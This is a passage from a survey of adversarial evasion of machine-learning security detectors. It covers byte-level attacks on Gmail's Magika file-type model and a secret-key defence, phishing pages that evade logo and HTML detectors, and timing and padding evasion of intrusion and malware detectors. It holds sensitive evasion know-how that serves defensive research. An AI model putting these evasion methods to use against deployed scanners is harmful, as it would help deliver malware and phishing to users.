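$$P(\text{caught})=r\,d+(1-r)\,m$$

Suppose the right scanner catches 95% of the malware it receives and a wrong one catches 5%. If the router picks the right scanner 99% of the time, the pipeline catches 94% of the malware. If an attack reduces the router's accuracy to 10%, the pipeline catches 14%. Improving the right scanner from 95% to 99.9% would then raise the total only to 14.5%, because just 10% of the malware reaches it.

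This weakness does not depend on machine learning. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) described attacks that defeated the rules that detectors used to infer file types. Even simple, easily detected viruses got through without any change to their malicious code.

### A tiny part of the file, an ordinary part of the input

Magika reads 512 bytes from the beginning of a file, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end, or 1,536 in total. This keeps the time per file nearly constant for files of any size, but it also lets an attacker ignore everything outside those three segments.

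The model reads about 0.03% of a file of five million bytes. Thirteen changed bytes are 0.00026% of that file but 0.85% of what the model reads, equivalent to about 425 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The perturbation therefore looks very small relative to the file, but Nasr and colleagues consider it similar to other attacks relative to the model's input.

The attack is measured by the number of bytes changed because the size of each change means little here. Magika treats the 256 possible byte values as separate symbols, so replacing a byte with the next higher value is as large a change as any other replacement. The count is mainly useful for comparing how hard different models are to fool, and it is not a natural limit on the attacker.

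Magika is very accurate on ordinary files. Fratantonio and colleagues measured an average F1 score of 99% on 1.2 million held-out files, while the best older tool scored 88% on the types it supported. However, they had excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine flagged as malicious, because malware is more likely to disguise its type. This made the labels more reliable but removed the files that matter most to a malware scanner.

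Fratantonio and colleagues also warned that attackers could use the published model to find small changes to a file that would mislead it, and that making the model resistant would take significant work. Gmail added Magika to its existing file-type checks because Magika recognised many important types better, and Gmail came to rely on it for those types.

### Changing the verdict

When the study began, Gmail's version of Magika had the same parameters as the published version, so anyone could get white-box access to part of Gmail's defences by downloading the published version.

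White-box access matters because the attacker can't try every possible change. There are 391,680 ways to change one of the 1,536 bytes and about 77 billion ways to change two. Nasr and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack on language models. It uses the gradient to identify the most promising changes, tests a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

They tested the attack on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised. At first they did not require the altered files to still open. Without that requirement, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files, and more than half needed fewer than three changes.

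Many of those changes would have broken the file, so the researchers then limited the attack to bytes that the file's format left free. They did this for seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and ELF, the usual format for Linux programs. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 changed bytes, and 100% of the time when it could change more. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

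The 90% success rate in these tests measures how often Magika gave the wrong type, not how much malware Gmail would have delivered. Another check might have corrected the error, or the wrong scanner might have caught the file anyway. The 1,130 files came from Magika's test set, which excluded files known to be malicious. They are reasonable substitutes for malware because Magika identifies a file's format, not its purpose. Nasr and colleagues checked that malicious functions still worked in the files from their Gmail demonstration, but they did not check this across all the formats.

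### One malicious PDF

The researchers first got the Gmail team's permission to test the whole pipeline with a single malicious PDF. They then emailed it to another account they controlled, and Gmail delivered the message.

The attack depended on three conditions. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that signatures would not stop it. The altered file also had to mislead conventional file-type tools, since Gmail does not rely on Magika alone. Finally, the file had no .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified them.

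The missing extension makes the attack less practical. The file still opened in a PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the victim might have to restore the extension first. Recipients may also be less willing to open a file whose type they don't recognise.

The demonstration proves that an attacker could get at least one malicious file through every stage of the pipeline, which a test of Magika alone could not have shown. It does not give a success rate. The published account also does not compare this result with sending the same PDF without an extension but with its original bytes, so we cannot tell how much misleading the model contributed to the delivery.

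### Why a retrained model was still vulnerable

An obvious response is to run a different model in Gmail from the published one. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways of making the private model different. They considered transfer attacks by someone who knows Magika's design and training method and can collect similar data. Their own substitute models used a collection of 20 million files.

The simplest option is to retrain the same design with a different random seed, the number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training files. Attacks built on one such model succeeded against another 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. When attackers had direct access to the target, changing five bytes had been enough to succeed 90% of the time.

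Retraining helped only partly because both models learn from similar files. All PDFs share some structure, and any accurate model will use it. Each model also has quirks that depend on its random seed. An attack on a single substitute model exploits both shared weaknesses and quirks, but only the shared weaknesses reliably carry over to the target.

An attacker can concentrate on the shared weaknesses by training $N$ substitutes and looking for a change that raises their average loss:

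$$\max_{x'\in A(x)}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_i(x'),y\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th substitute and $y$ the file's true type. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part that all models share and a peculiar part of the same length, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between the attacker's average gradient and the target's gradient is then

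$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+1/N}}$$

This gives 0.5 for one substitute and 0.69 for sixteen. It can't exceed 0.71, because the attacker still doesn't know the target's peculiarities. In the experiments, adding a single substitute noticeably improved the attack, and training more made it nearly as effective as one made directly on the target, so real file-type models evidently share more than this example assumes.

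Other ways of separating the two models failed for similar reasons. A private model with a different architecture was harder to attack using one substitute, but attackers could train substitutes with a variety of architectures. The researchers also tried reading the 1,536 bytes from secret positions, shifted by up to a few hundred bytes. The attack again succeeded more than 90% of the time, using as many as 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions. An attacker who first inferred the likely positions from the target's outputs needed fewer substitutes.

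Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the model trained against changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% when it trained against changes of 15 bytes. If the loss of two percentage points carried over to Gmail's mix of files, Magika would misidentify two billion more files for every 100 billion it processed. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model had trained against still succeeded almost every time.

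The last of these attempts used a method from Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They studied companies that keep a large image classifier on their servers and release a smaller version for phones. Across 19 pairs of models, an attacker with the small version could fool the large one with between one-tenth and one-hundredth of the queries. Their defence, similarity unpairing, adjusts the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's:

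$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,C$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss, which keeps the public model accurate. $C$ measures how similar the two models' gradients are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $C$. For Magika, training this way weakened attacks built on the published model alone and hardly affected its accuracy. But an attacker who trained more models with the same method recovered most of the attack's lost effectiveness.

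### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted divides the 1,536 bytes from each file into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key before the private model reads it. It uses one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that encrypts data by substituting, rearranging and mixing it over repeated rounds. The model learns file types from the scrambled bytes.

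Full AES encryption would make this learning almost impossible. It normally uses ten or more rounds, after which changing one byte of a block changes the whole block unpredictably. The first 16 bytes of a PDF include a version number, so the first encrypted blocks of two PDFs with different version numbers would have nothing recognisable in common. But after a single round, similar blocks still have enough in common for a model to learn from. Each block is also scrambled separately, so a difference in one doesn't affect the others.

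An attacker who does not know the key can train substitute models only with other keys. These substitutes learn from differently scrambled bytes, so they share fewer weaknesses with Gmail's model. The attacker also has far too many keys to try, whereas the positions from which the model reads could be shifted in only a limited number of ways.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with its own key and seed. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not have come from transfer between models, since changing enough bytes at random also causes errors.

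The researchers report that one round does not greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary files, but further rounds do. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Accuracy fell much further when they used a variant in which each block's encryption depends on the previous block.

The 20% is not directly comparable with the earlier 90% for 13 bytes. Attackers changing 13 bytes had the exact model and had to keep seven formats valid, whereas those changing 50 bytes had no access to the target's parameters. Part of the improvement therefore comes from no longer running the published model. The other private models are a fairer comparison, and attackers with many substitute models regained most of their success against them.

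Gmail keeps the key and the private model's parameters secret. The method is public, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, and Nasr and colleagues released the code for it. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), which proposed an early defence of this kind for images, points out that the defender can replace the key by retraining the model. Training the first version of Magika took almost seven days on a computer with one graphics card, so replacing the key is slower than changing a password but feasible for Google.

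In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) defeated an earlier defence that used a secret key to shuffle the pixels within blocks of an image. Without recovering the key, they trained a replacement for the secret shuffle, adjusting it until the defended model classified images correctly, and used it to calculate the attack. This required the defended model's parameters, which an attacker on Gmail does not have. If those parameters leaked, keeping the key secret might not be enough.

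Secret keys can also reduce accuracy more on other tasks. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), a secret-key defence lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from about 80% to 72%. Nasr and colleagues suspect that their method works for Magika because file types differ so much that the differences remain detectable after scrambling. They don't know whether it would work where the differences are subtler, as they may be between malicious and harmless programs of the same type.

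The key also offers little protection against an attacker who can query the deployed system. In another test, an attacker who searched directly against the defended model succeeded more often than one who relied on substitute models. Nasr and colleagues accept that a large enough search could still get past the defence.

### Whether it is enough not to be the weakest component

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to mislead that attackers would do better elsewhere. They argue that this, rather than robustness against every attack, is the right goal for a component of a larger system.

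The argument is sound if attackers choose the route that takes the least work. Suppose misleading the router takes one day and fooling the PDF scanner takes ten. Hardening the router until misleading it takes ten days makes the system ten times as much work to attack. Hardening it further, to 100 days, adds no protection because attackers would turn to the scanner, so any accuracy lost in that second step would be wasted.

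To know when to stop, however, the defender must know how difficult the other routes are. The study did not measure how hard it is to fool the specialised scanners or the conventional file-type checks, so Magika may still be the weakest component. It measured the difficulty of misleading Magika by the number of bytes changed, which the researchers acknowledge is an imperfect measure of real effort. Fifty bytes is not many for an attacker, since most common formats leave room for more than a thousand.

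Which component is easiest to attack can also change. If someone finds an easy way to query the private model, or if the key and parameters leak, the router may become the weakest component again without any change to Gmail. A defender who accepts this goal has to keep comparing the components after deployment.

### Whether to publish a security model

Publishing Magika clearly helped the attack. It gave the researchers the exact parameters that Gmail was using, and they needed to change far fewer bytes than when they had to train their own model. The published design also made it easier to build good substitute models once Gmail's parameters differed from the published ones.

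Nasr and colleagues nevertheless favour publication, because it lets researchers study a system in real use and develop better defences. They say that their work led to a fix and that none of their attacks still works against Gmail. They withheld their attack code from the public but offered it to universities on request.

The case gives their view only limited support. The researchers worked for the company that owned the system, several of them had developed Magika, and the Gmail team cooperated with them, so they could have done much of the same work on an unpublished model. Publication is more useful for what it lets outsiders find, which this study does not measure.

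Hong and colleagues propose the more modest test that publishing a model should not make the private one easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues believe their defence passes. The experiment with 512 substitutes supports that claim for transfer attacks, but Nasr and colleagues do not rule out that attacks built on unrelated models might also work.

Separating the two models protects Google but not other users of the public one. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published the month after the study, reports more than a million downloads a month and support for over 200 file types, but does not discuss adversarial attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika's original version, so their success rates may not apply to 1.0. Still, any organisation that uses the public model to choose which scanner examines a file lets attackers practise on an exact copy, as Gmail once did. The consequences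 are less serious in a code editor, where a misidentified file would only be displayed in the wrong colours.

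## What phishers do to evade detectors

The researchers who misled Gmail's file-type model had Google's permission. Phishing offers some evidence of what criminals do, because phishers put their pages on the open web, where defenders collect them by the million. A phishing page has to get past a detector and then persuade a person to type in a password or card number, so a change that helps it evade the detector may also make it less convincing.

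### What each kind of detector leaves free

A detector can judge a page by its address, code or appearance. The simplest address check is a blocklist of known phishing addresses, which seldom flags a harmless site but can't recognise a new phishing site. Classifiers trained on addresses can recognise new ones by looking for signs such as a misspelt brand name. With either method, the phisher can still put anything on the page, and can move it to a new address once the old one is on a blocklist.

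Some detectors compute features from a page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. They might count hidden elements, or measure the share of links that lead to other sites. Such detectors need little computing power, which is why security companies still favour them, according to Saha Roy and Nilizadeh's *PhishLang* (2026). But different HTML can produce the same picture on the screen, so a phisher can change the features without changing what the visitor sees.

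*Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (Abuadbba, Ahmed and Wang, 2022) studied 13,000 phishing pages that imitated brands such as Facebook and PayPal. It attributed missed detections to the models' dependence on page addresses and content. Security vendors on VirusTotal did not detect any of a set of new, hand-made phishing pages in the first four days.

Visual detectors compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. Phishpedia, a research system, finds the logo in a screenshot and measures its similarity to every logo on a reference list. It flags the page if

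$$\max_b\, s(\ell, r_b)\ge\tau\quad\text{and the page's domain does not belong to the best-matching brand}$$

Here $\ell$ is the logo on the page, $r_b$ is the reference logo of brand $b$, $s$ is the similarity score and $\tau$ is a threshold, typically 0.83. A phisher can't use the brand's real domain, so they need a logo that people still recognise but whose similarity score is below $\tau$. Phishpedia then doesn't treat the page as imitating any brand.

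### Pages that a commercial detector was unsure about

At a July 2022 seminar on machine-learning security, several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) tried to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its deployed phishing detector, which used deep learning to judge pages by their appearance.

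In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages because their scores lay close to the boundary between the classes. Experts had to sort these pages by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 of the rest, and two researchers tried to infer what each phisher had done to avoid detection.

Apruzzese and colleagues found a company name in an altered style on 25 pages, a blurry logo on 23 and cropping on 20. The company's name was missing from 16 pages, 13 had no logo and 11 had a stretched one. Some pages combined several tactics, so the counts for all tactics total 147. The researchers observe that these techniques have been known for decades and still evade modern systems.

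The 100 pages were drawn from those the detector classified with low confidence, so they are not a random sample of evasive phishing. They exclude any page the detector confidently classified as harmless, which would rule out pages from an attacker who ran an optimiser until the score was well clear of the threshold. The labels are also guesses about intent. A phisher may have blurred a logo to lower its similarity score, or may just have enlarged a small image.

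Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 competition in which teams had to evade a phishing detector that they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the winners may have spent much more time on their attack. The usual measure of an attacker's effort, the number of queries, leaves out this time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave a cost in money and none accounted for people's work.

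An automated search can also be harder against a deployed system than in a laboratory. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks that send many queries. Because the verdict depends on several layers and comes after a delay, a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) similarly object that most robustness tests in phishing research attack a single neural network, not the whole detector.

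### Visual detectors on real phishing pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) used far more pages in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They started with 15.7 million addresses, dated July 2021 to July 2023, from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which collects reports from security vendors, banks and internet providers. Their crawler could still open 6.1 million of them. After removing error pages and limiting the number of similar-looking pages, they had 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

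Researchers gave seven published detectors the same brand information, then tested six on their full collection of phishing pages and the seventh on a sample. They reported a 20.7% drop in performance from curated to real data. The six detectors missed an average of 39% even of the pages that imitated brands on their reference lists.

Much of this drop may come from gaps in Phishpedia's list of brands and logos rather than from evasion. Phishpedia caught 74% of the pages that imitated brands on its list, and 88% after the researchers added more versions of the logos. When they included brands that were not on the list, its detection rate fell to 70%. A phisher could exploit these gaps deliberately, but could also benefit from them without knowing about Phishpedia.

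PhishZoo, an older system, caught the most phishing pages in the full collection (78%), but it also flagged 94% of legitimate ones.

Ji and colleagues inspected 6,000 phishing pages that detectors had missed, 1,000 for each of six detectors, and described three ways the pages evaded detection. One way is to exploit a step in the detector's procedure. For example, PhishIntention flags a page only if it finds a form asking for credentials, so a page that shows a QR code instead can get past it. Another is to visibly change the logo, such as by recolouring it, adding text or removing it. Pages with such changes made up 74% of the Phishpedia failures and 35% of the PhishZoo failures. The most common change among the Phishpedia failures, at 19%, was an outdated logo, which may only mean that the phisher had reused an old template.

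The remaining way to evade detection is to use a logo that looks right to a person but scores below the threshold, as a logo with a computed perturbation would. Ji and colleagues analysed 206 such pages that Phishpedia had missed, and 190 of them scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. They suggest that this could indicate deliberate manipulation, but the evidence is weak. Because they selected pages that Phishpedia had missed and whose logos looked right, the logos would tend to score a little below the threshold even if nobody had tampered with them. Comparing each logo with the file the phisher had copied might have settled this, but the researchers did not know which file that was.

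The researchers also made their own altered versions of 110 brands' logos and placed them on pages with addresses resembling the brands' real ones. The table shows how often Phishpedia flagged these pages.

| Change to the logo | Pages flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Most effective of five computed perturbations | 53% |
| Switching between upper and lower case | 36% |
| Blurring | 32% |
| New colours | 18% |
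| Removal | 11% |

Changes that anyone could make with an image editor evaded detectors better than computed changes did. But the computed changes had to be hard to see, and the researchers calculated them on one model before transferring them to others. An optimiser that could choose freely among colours, fonts and crops might beat both, but the researchers did not test one.

### Searching for changes to the code

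*Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated attack on detectors that read a page's code. The attack needs only the detector's score, not its gradient. It uses 16 kinds of change to the page's HTML, such as adding links that the browser does not display, that leave the page looking and working as before. It first tries the changes that need making only once and keeps each one that lowers the score. It then tries the repeatable changes in rounds, keeping the best result each time. It queries the detector at most 36 times per page.

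Saha Roy and Nilizadeh ran this attack with 35 queries against PhishLang, a detector they had built from a small language model. PhishLang reads the parts of a page's code most relevant to phishing, such as forms, links and scripts. It missed 13% of the 6,725 attacked pages, compared with about 4% of phishing pages without the attack. After patches, it missed 1.4%. Some of the patches skip elements that the browser would not display, which removes the attacker's additions before the model reads them. As with the hardened malware detectors, this result covers only the kinds of change used to prepare the defence.

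A phisher attacking a detector on a company's servers would rarely see a score after each attempt. PhishLang, however, runs entirely in the user's browser and its code is public, so a phisher could query a private copy as often as they liked. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh still argue that real attackers do not target specific models and prefer tactics that work on many detectors. This is plausible, since one phishing page may face several blocklists and browsers, but they offer no direct evidence of how phishers choose their tactics.

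The phishing detector PhishLang ran on newly registered sites from September 2023 to January 2024, and researchers confirmed by hand that 2,388 of the pages it flagged were phishing. Of these, 32% used a recognised evasive technique, such as hiding behaviour in scripts or disguising text by encoding it. This figure excludes pages that evaded PhishLang.

Researchers checked PhishLang's verdicts against VirusTotal and found 261 phishing pages that PhishLang had missed. Of these, 82 had CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep automated visitors out, and 36 used QR codes. Another 118 were in Japanese, Spanish, German or Italian, which were rare in the training data. The phishers behind those 118 pages probably chose the language to suit their victims and got past the detector by accident.

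### The page must also deceive a person

A page that gets past a detector is useless to the phisher if visitors see through it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether 470 people in the United States would see through such pages. They first trained a detector that read HTML and caught 98% of phishing pages, with a false positive rate of 4%. They then made four kinds of change to phishing pages: a row of small images at the bottom, spelling mistakes, a password box that shows what the visitor types, and a new background image. They kept the versions that got past the detector.

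They also used 28 of the 100 real pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had examined. Half of the participants judged screenshots of ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones, and the other half judged a mixture of legitimate, altered and real evasive pages.

| Phishing pages shown | Judged to be phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered with spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Altered in one of the other three ways | 50–56% |
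| Real evasive pages | 63% |

Only the spelling mistakes made the altered pages clearly easier to recognise as phishing. The other three changes made no statistically significant difference, although one of them replaced the entire background. Even participants who identified an altered page as phishing rarely mentioned the change that had got it past the detector, unless that change was a spelling mistake.

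People recognised the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing, but the evasive changes may not be the reason. These pages covered only eight of the 15 brands in the study and came from a different source. Yuan and colleagues say the pages had bypassed the commercial detector, but Apruzzese and colleagues say only that the detector gave uncertain results for them.

The need to deceive people limits a phisher less when the detector catches more ordinary phishing. If a page gets past the detector with probability $p$ and then deceives a visitor with probability $q$, it succeeds with probability $pq$. Against a detector that catches 98% of ordinary phishing, an ordinary page that deceives 49% of visitors succeeds with probability $0.02\times0.49\approx0.01$. A page with spelling mistakes that deceives only 15% of visitors but always gets past the detector succeeds with probability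 0.15, about 15 times as often.

If a detector catches only half of ordinary phishing pages, an ordinary page succeeds with probability 0.25, and the misspelt page does worse. Spelling mistakes help the phisher only if the detector would catch more than about 69% of ordinary pages. The other three changes barely affect $q$, so they help against nearly any detector they fool. The risk that people will notice therefore gives phishers a reason to avoid only some clumsy changes, and only when the detector is weak.

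These figures come from people who knew they were looking for phishing. Yuan and colleagues chose this setup to estimate users' best performance. Distracted people would probably notice less, which would give the phisher more freedom. But the screenshots left out the page's address, and seeing it might have alerted some participants.

### Whether phishers use optimisers

The 100 commercial cases and the larger collection both support the claim that simple changes can get real phishing pages past some detectors. They do not show that phishers never use algorithms, much less that algorithmic attacks do not matter. Apruzzese and colleagues ended the presentation of their paper by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered that they could not prove it yet.

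Two papers on intrusion detection cite Apruzzese and colleagues for claims of different strength. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports only that they could not identify an attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them in arguing that gradient-based attacks are impractical, partly because outsiders cannot see or query the model. That reason does not apply to a phishing detector that anyone can install in a browser.

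How much the missing evidence shows depends on whether investigators would have recognised a computed change. Suppose that an optimiser produced a tenth of all evasive pages, and that analysts examined a random sample of 100. If they could recognise nine out of ten computed pages, the chance of their finding none would be

$$(1-0.1\times0.9)^{100}\approx0.00008$$

so finding none would be strong evidence that optimisers were less common than that. If they could recognise only one in twenty, the chance would be

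$$(1-0.1\times0.05)^{100}\approx0.61$$

and finding none would tell them very little.

Analysts probably recognise few of the changes that phishers use a program to find. A blurred logo looks the same whether the phisher tried one setting or let a program try a thousand, and a logo with only tiny pixel changes looks untouched. The AI Incident Database has a similar gap, because it can include only attacks that someone noticed, understood and reported. Better evidence could come from software seized from phishers, or from a detector's logs if they showed a series of nearly identical pages with steadily falling scores.

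Phishers may also have had little reason to use an optimiser, because they could often get past existing defences with an old trick or with none. When PhishLang found ordinary phishing pages, Google's Safe Browsing blocklist already included 51% of them and Microsoft's SmartScreen 34%. For pages with evasive scripts, the figures were 35% and 27%.

Phishers' behaviour while blurring and cropping still work is a poor guide to what they would do if those methods failed. Some might turn to CAPTCHAs and QR codes, and others might start to calculate which changes would fool the detector. A gradient attack can be easier, as it was against Gmail's file-type model, whose parameters anyone could download. Nasr and colleagues add that attackers could also search without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best.

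Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence which stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common. This holds even if some attackers use optimisers. For a visual phishing detector, it favours updating the list of logos and reading the text in them before defending against invisible changes to pixels. After that, the defender needs to test the detector against an automated search, because the changes that still work may be ones that people would not find by hand.

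## Whether retraining protects intrusion and malware detectors

A phisher can open a browser and see whether it blocks a page. Someone breaking into a company's network usually can't tell whether an intrusion detector has flagged them, because its alerts go to the people who run the network. The detector may also change from one day to the next as they retrain it on recent traffic. Some researchers conclude that evasion attacks on intrusion detectors are impractical. Malware detectors are retrained too, but studies from 2026 suggest that retraining protects them much less.

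### From packets to features

A network carries data in packets, and an intrusion detector groups related packets into flows. *NOS-Gate* (2026), which describes a detector for home internet gateways, defines a flow by its protocol and its source and destination addresses and ports. The detector divides time into equal windows and computes features for each flow in each window, such as the number of packets and the gaps between them, without reading the packets' contents.

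Many features depend on one another. If a flow has $n$ packets, then

$$\text{duration}=(n-1)\times\text{average gap}$$

A flow of 101 packets with an average gap of 0.2 seconds lasts 20 seconds. An attacker who wants it to last 40 seconds must send more packets or leave longer gaps, and either choice changes another feature. In an image, an attacker can change one pixel without changing the others.

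*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023, revised March 2026) lists further limits on what an attacker can change. The attacked computer determines the size and timing of its replies. The destination address has to stay the same, and a packet with a faulty header never reaches its intended program. An attacker can still pad packets, send extra ones or delay them, but must first guess which of these changes affect the detector.

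It is hard for attackers to guess what will evade a detector without feedback. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker who could read the detector's output would already control so much of the network that trial and error would be enough. Outsiders could watch for indirect signs, such as slower responses, but these also vary with ordinary network load. They could also train a substitute model, but the study that elShehaby and Matrawy consider the most practical example gave the attacker half of the target's training data. The argument is weaker for a system that automatically blocks suspicious connections, since the attacker can see the connection fail.

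Malware authors get feedback more easily. According to *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise them until no scanner flags them.

### Attacks prepared on an old model

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether retraining makes an attacker's knowledge outdated. They built three detectors using CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of ordinary traffic and staged attacks, and retrained them daily for three days. Each training set mixed the new day's records with earlier ones, so that the models would not forget older attacks.

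The attacker had white-box access to one day's model and used its gradients to attack that model and the models from the next two days. The table shows the detectors' accuracy under PGD, a many-step gradient attack.

| Detector | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
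| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

Retraining removed most of the attack's effect, although none of the new training data contained adversarial examples. But accuracy also counts errors on harmless traffic, and the researchers had altered the harmless test records as well as the malicious ones. The convolutional network still caught 92% of malicious records on the first day, so most of its errors were false alarms, which an intruder has little reason to cause. The fully connected network caught 50% of malicious records on the first day and 86% two days later, when the outdated attack still hid about one in seven.

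The support vector machine's full recovery is surprising because this model adds up weighted features, so an old attack loses its effect only if retraining changes the weights considerably. Some attacks on Gmail's file-type model still worked after retraining on similar data, so the recovery here may have depended heavily on how much the traffic changed between days.

The experiment did not test an attacker who obtains the new model after each update, or one who poisons the updates. Its attacker changed the features directly and did not have to produce packets that would give those values.

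### A smaller detector without retraining

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* tested whether a neural network's design could protect it. The tests covered about 2,200 configurations, which varied in the number of layers, the number of features and the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. Networks with fewer layers were harder to attack. Cutting the features from 123 to 30 also helped, but in some tests attacks succeeded more often with 12 features than with 30.

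The best design had one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input. The attacks succeeded against it less than 30% of the time when each feature could change by up to 0.5, which is half a standard deviation for the numerical features. Against deeper ReLU networks that used all the features, they succeeded more than 50% of the time, even after adversarial training.

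The researchers did not report how the small network would have done with adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show that such training is useless. They attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, since a unit that outputs zero also passes back a gradient of zero. A better attack might therefore succeed, as better attacks did against image defences that hid their gradients. The researchers did not test retraining or attacks with real packets, and all their attacks used gradients.

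### Changes made without seeing the model

An attacker can also change traffic blindly, for example by adding random bytes to packets. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this the most practical attack on intrusion detectors. They expect retraining to have little effect on it, because it uses no information about the model that could go out of date. Neither of their studies tested that prediction.

*When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) studies how an attacker's blind changes affect detectors that drift has already weakened. Some changes lowered the detection rate further, but others raised it. Without feedback, the attacker can't tell which has happened.

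Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, changed timing more systematically by exploiting the windows that industrial intrusion detectors use to compute features. Suppose a detector flags more than 100 packets in a ten-second window, and an attacker sends 120 just before a window ends. If the last 30 arrive slightly later, the detector counts 90 in one window and 30 in the next. The packets' contents and order stay the same.

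The attack needs no queries and no substitute model, though the attacker has to estimate the window's length. Ennaji and colleagues tested it on two industrial datasets with three types of classifier. Detection worsened for attacks whose flows had enough packets to spread across windows and hardly changed for other attacks. An attack that queried the detector succeeded more often but needed many queries per window.

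*Tracing the Chain* (2026) tested a detector that looks for intruders who relay a connection through several compromised computers. The detector matches the traffic entering a machine with the traffic leaving it. Modest random delays harmed detection more than tripling the number of packets did, which is more evidence that timing matters.

Retraining could help against attacks that delay their traffic to evade detection if the new training set contained such traffic with the right labels. But to label it, defenders would first have to find attacks that the detector had missed.

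### How a detector adapts to new malware

Defenders can retrain a model on a fixed schedule or only when they detect drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares both policies with no retraining. Under either policy, defenders must select new samples, label them and update the model.

Labelling is expensive because experts have to examine programs by hand or run them in isolation. In network traffic, harmless samples also far outnumber attacks. *Tracing the Chain* gives the example of a network with a million pairs of connections an hour, ten of which belong to an intruder. A 1% false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms an hour. Analysts who checked 500 alarms at random would find, on average, at most 0.5 real cases.

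Many systems therefore use a drift detector to select the samples least like the training data. CADE, for example, uses a neural network to compress each file into a short list of numbers, arranged so that files of the same class lie close together. It then computes, for each class $i$,

$$a_i=\frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{b\,\tilde d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the file's distance from the centre of class $i$, $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance for training files in that class, and $b$ is a constant. The drift score is the smallest $a_i$, so a file scores high only if it is unusual for both harmless programs and malware.

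Another drift detector, Transcendent, calculates the share of each class's training files that fit the class no better than a new file does. If the shares are 60% for malware and 10% for harmless programs, it multiplies 0.6 by 1 − 0.1 to get a score of 0.54. A file with 5% for both classes scores 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. Low scores indicate drift, so this file goes to an analyst first.

Retraining a model mostly on new samples can make it worse at detecting old ones, and *SEED* (2026) points out that old malware families and patterns often reappear.

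AdvDA, a detector for Windows malware, tries to learn from old and new files together. It minimises

$$L_{\text{old}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{new}}+\lambda_2\,\Omega$$

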